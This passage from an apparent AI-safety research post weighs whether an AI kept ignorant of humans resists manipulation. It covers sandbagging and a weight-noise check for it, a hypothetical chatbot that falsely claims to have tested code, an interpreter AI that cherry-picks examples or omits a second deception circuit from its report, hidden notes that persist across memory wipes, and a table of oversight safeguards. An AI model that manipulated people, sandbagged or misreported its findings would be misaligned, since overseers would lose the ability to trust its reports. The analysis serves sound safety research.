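In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered hiding information about people from an AI, but for a different reason. He worried that an AI trained to answer questions would learn to predict what people would say instead of answering honestly. If it knew too little about people to predict them, it might answer honestly. He concluded that this probably was not a good approach, because some information would always leak. Anything people have made gives some indication of how they think.

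Christiano also objects in general to "security through obscurity", meaning defences that work only while an opponent does not know certain facts. Cryptographers prefer a system that stays secure when the opponent knows everything about it except a key. Facts about people make a poor key because nobody can change them once an AI has learned them. Christiano prefers methods that work even if the AI understands people well, though he might return to hiding information if those failed.

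His objection is strong against a system that keeps getting more capable and keeps what it learns. It is weaker against a fixed system that operators can reset, because they can erase a fact from its memory even though the fact remains true. Shah made a similar distinction in the dialogue. He mostly accepted that an AI without models of humans would be safer if it were somewhat more intelligent than humans, but he found it much more frightening at far higher levels, where it might want resources, study the people who controlled them and learn very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on such a system forever. A safety case would have to specify the level of capability it covers and stop applying once the AI passes that level.

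### Whether knowledge becomes skill

In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) adapt inability arguments to manipulation. A direct argument is that the AI tried to manipulate people in realistic tests and failed. An indirect argument is that the AI lacks an ability that manipulation requires, and they list three: situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind (working out what others believe and want). They consider the indirect argument weaker because it assumes that the list is complete and because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

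A science-only AI would probably be good at planning, since long experiments require it. Its situational awareness would improve as it studied how other AI systems work and what their developers trained them to do. An indirect argument would then depend almost entirely on the AI lacking theory of mind, and the source model contains a great deal of information about that subject.

The direct argument is better but needs a lot of people. Dassanayake and colleagues give an example of a threshold: 99% confidence that the AI succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. If it never succeeds in $n$ independent attempts, that requires

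$$0.999^n \le 0.01,$$

or about 4,600 attempts per task. A single success raises the number to roughly 6,600. All 76,977 participants in the largest political persuasion study would be enough for 16 tasks, with one participant per attempt. Most would also know less about the subject than a professional reviewer does, so their answers might not show how reviewers would behave.

Evaluators also have to be sure that the AI did its best. Goemans and colleagues distinguish two reasons it might not have: the evaluators may have used poor prompts or tools, or the AI may be sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. Sandbagging on a manipulation test is itself a way of deceiving people. An AI that was ignorant of people would struggle to do it, because it would have to know that somebody was testing it and what they hoped to see. Once the AI has studied a chatbot that behaves differently under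 evaluation, operators can no longer assume that it would struggle. Dassanayake and colleagues describe one check for sandbagging, which involves adding noise to the model's weights. Noise should make an honest model gradually worse, so an improvement suggests that the model had been holding back.

Fine-tuning is the usual way to bring out hidden abilities, but training a science-only AI on persuasion would destroy the ignorance it is supposed to have. Operators could instead train a copy and delete it afterwards. Suppose a copy made before the AI studied a source model needs $N_0$ practice conversations to reach the threshold, and a copy made afterwards needs $N_1$. If $N_1$ is much smaller than $N_0$, the study taught the AI something useful about people, even if neither copy could persuade anyone at first. The experiment in which descriptions of Pangolin helped a model learn to answer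 in German suggests that this could happen.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that an AI would stay unable to manipulate people. Even if developers could find the part of an AI that manipulates people and switch it off, the AI would still need a general ability to teach itself new skills, such as repairing a machine that nobody has invented yet. Since manipulation helps with almost any goal, he expects the AI to use that ability to relearn it. He treats keeping an AI unaware of people as a separate approach, and objects that information about people leaks and that he cannot see what important work such an AI could do.

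The rebuilding argument depends on the AI having both a goal that manipulation would serve and evidence to learn from. General reasoning about physics won't show it which arguments a tired reviewer accepts. An AI that studies proteins has neither the reviewers' reactions nor a record of anyone else's, so it could remain ignorant for a while. An interpreter has a source model, which is a large store of such evidence, so Byrnes's argument is much stronger in that case.

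He thinks it is more promising to work on motivation, using a detector that recognises when an AI is thinking about manipulating people and makes it drop the thought. He expects that developers could build a detector that mostly works, but perhaps never one that always does. A science-only AI makes the detector's job easier at first because it has few thoughts about people. But an AI that interprets another model's internals would constantly think about flattery and deception, and the detector would have to distinguish studying manipulation from planning it.

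### Whether overseers could notice

Garrabrant has come to think that this is the main reason to avoid human models. In the dialogue he explained that when he first argued that modelling people is close to manipulating them, he was mostly concerned with whether overseers could tell the two apart, although the argument had sounded like a warning that one could turn into the other. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of hard work, people might learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. He had no hope that they could distinguish an AI that models people for a good purpose from one that does so to manipulate them.

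On this view, a boundary is useful if it excludes everything dangerous and still allows enough useful work. "Think about transistors and never about people" might be such a boundary. Garrabrant and Shah would also exclude general reasoning about agents, because an AI could scheme against whoever controls it without knowing that they are human.

When an AI has no reason to think about people, overseers can treat any sign that it is doing so as a warning. If the AI studies a language model, thinking about people becomes an ordinary part of its job, and overseers have to judge what each thought is for. They lose the simple warning sign even if the AI gains no skill at manipulating people, so a test that found no such gain would not fully answer Garrabrant's concern.

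A commenter on the 2019 post objected that the argument from closeness would also count against harmless models. A data scientist working for the police might train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that they don't waste time on the others. Nobody would tell her to stop because her model was too close to one that commits the perfect crime. This is a good reply to the idea that prediction readily turns into action, because her model is a formula that produces one number per case and cannot plan. It is a weaker reply to Garrabrant's later view, because people can inspect such a formula and see that it is not planning a crime, but they cannot yet do this for a general reasoner that has studied thousands of unsolved cases.

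Shah accepted that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. His idea of it included examining an AI's reasoning, searching its network for signs of deception and testing what it would do in other situations. Such oversight gives the AI more information about people, but he thought it was worthwhile because overseers who see only results may approve an AI that gets them in a strange and dangerous way. He also doubted that anyone could train an AI to reason well about science in general without learning from people, and he thought methods based on human oversight were over 100 times more likely to work. Garrabrant did not claim that his own approach was likely to work. He wanted some researchers to pursue it because so few were doing so and its risks were different.

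They disagree mostly about how good oversight can become, which an operator does not have to settle in general. For an interpreter, the operator needs to know whether a particular researcher can catch a misleading report about a particular network.

### A report on a deception circuit

Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells users it has tested their code when it has not, and a researcher asks a science-only AI to find out why. The AI finds one feature that is active when no test has been run and another that is active when the user seems unable to check. When both are active, a third feature makes the chatbot more likely to claim it ran the test. Suppressing the second feature reduces false claims from 40% to 5%. The AI writes a report on this circuit.

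To write it, the AI has to represent that a speaker's honesty can depend on what the listener can check. This is general knowledge about communication, and the AI's own reader can't check everything either. The AI might never connect the two. Operators could test whether it does by having it write reports for two kinds of reader, one with access to the raw data and one without, and comparing the reports.

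Now suppose that the explanation fails on 30% of prompts, and that training has rewarded the AI for reports that researchers accept. The AI could mislead the researcher without any skill at persuasion, by choosing examples that work. But she can run the chatbot herself on prompts drawn at random. With ten prompts, her chance of seeing no failure is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If she uses only the AI's examples, she may see no failures however many she runs. A claim about a circuit is much easier to check this way than a design for a transit system, because nobody can build a transit system repeatedly to test the design.

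She is less well protected against an omission. If the AI found a second deception circuit and left it out of its report, her ten prompts would probably not reveal it. Operators could test for this by training a chatbot with two known circuits, rewarding the AI for a short, tidy report, and recording whether it mentions both. They should run the same test on a copy of the AI that has studied only protein networks. If both copies leave out the second circuit equally often, the reward is the likely cause. If the copy that has studied deception leaves it out more often, or hides it better, its studies are the more likely cause.

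### Safeguards for the interpreter

Operators could restrict the interpreter in several ways. Each protects a different claim in the safety case, and each makes the explanation less useful.

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports contain only numbers | The channel to readers | People have to work out what the findings mean |
| Operators clear the AI's memory between tasks | The limit on what it learns | It cannot build on earlier findings |
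| Features have codes instead of names | Its ignorance of human concepts | It cannot judge which findings matter |
| It never studies circuits related to people | Its ignorance, and overseers' ability to notice a change | It cannot explain deception or flattery |

A numeric report leaves much less room for persuasion than a written one. Twenty effects, each rounded to a whole percentage from 0 to 100, can carry at most $20\log_2 101 \approx 133$ bits. A 500-word report using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could carry up to $500\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 6{,}644$ bits, about 50 times as much. The AI could still choose which twenty effects to report. Operators can largely prevent that by fixing the list of measurements in advance, but then they will learn only about what they thought to list. In the example above, the researcher would see the fall from 40% to 5% but get no explanation of what the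 second feature represents.

Clearing the AI's memory addresses the weakness that *Deep Ignorance* found, because knowledge from a prompt disappears with the prompt unless someone trains the AI on its own findings or lets it keep notes. Hidden notes are a difficulty, since the AI writes code and data files that a later session may read. Dassanayake and colleagues also raise the possibility that separate copies of an AI could pursue the same strategy without communicating. Clearing memory makes the AI much less useful for studying general mechanisms, which requires comparing many circuits, but only slightly less useful for answering a question about a single circuit.

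If features had codes instead of names, the AI wouldn't be told that feature 1173 is "flattering praise", but it could still find out what the feature does by steering with it, and could imitate the text that activates it. Codes therefore protect best when the AI has only recorded activations and no text. A human researcher can keep the list of names and translate the results. Of the four safeguards, this one probably interferes least with the research, because the AI's causal measurements are just as accurate without names.

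Excluding circuits related to people does the most for safety, because it restores the boundary that Garrabrant wanted. Thoughts about people would again be a reason to stop and investigate. Somebody would first have to sort the circuits, though, and could misclassify a feature that mixes two meanings. The AI could still explain how a language model does arithmetic or remembers chemistry. But deception, which operators most need explained, would be left to human researchers or to an AI that already understands people and works under the kind of oversight Shah favours.
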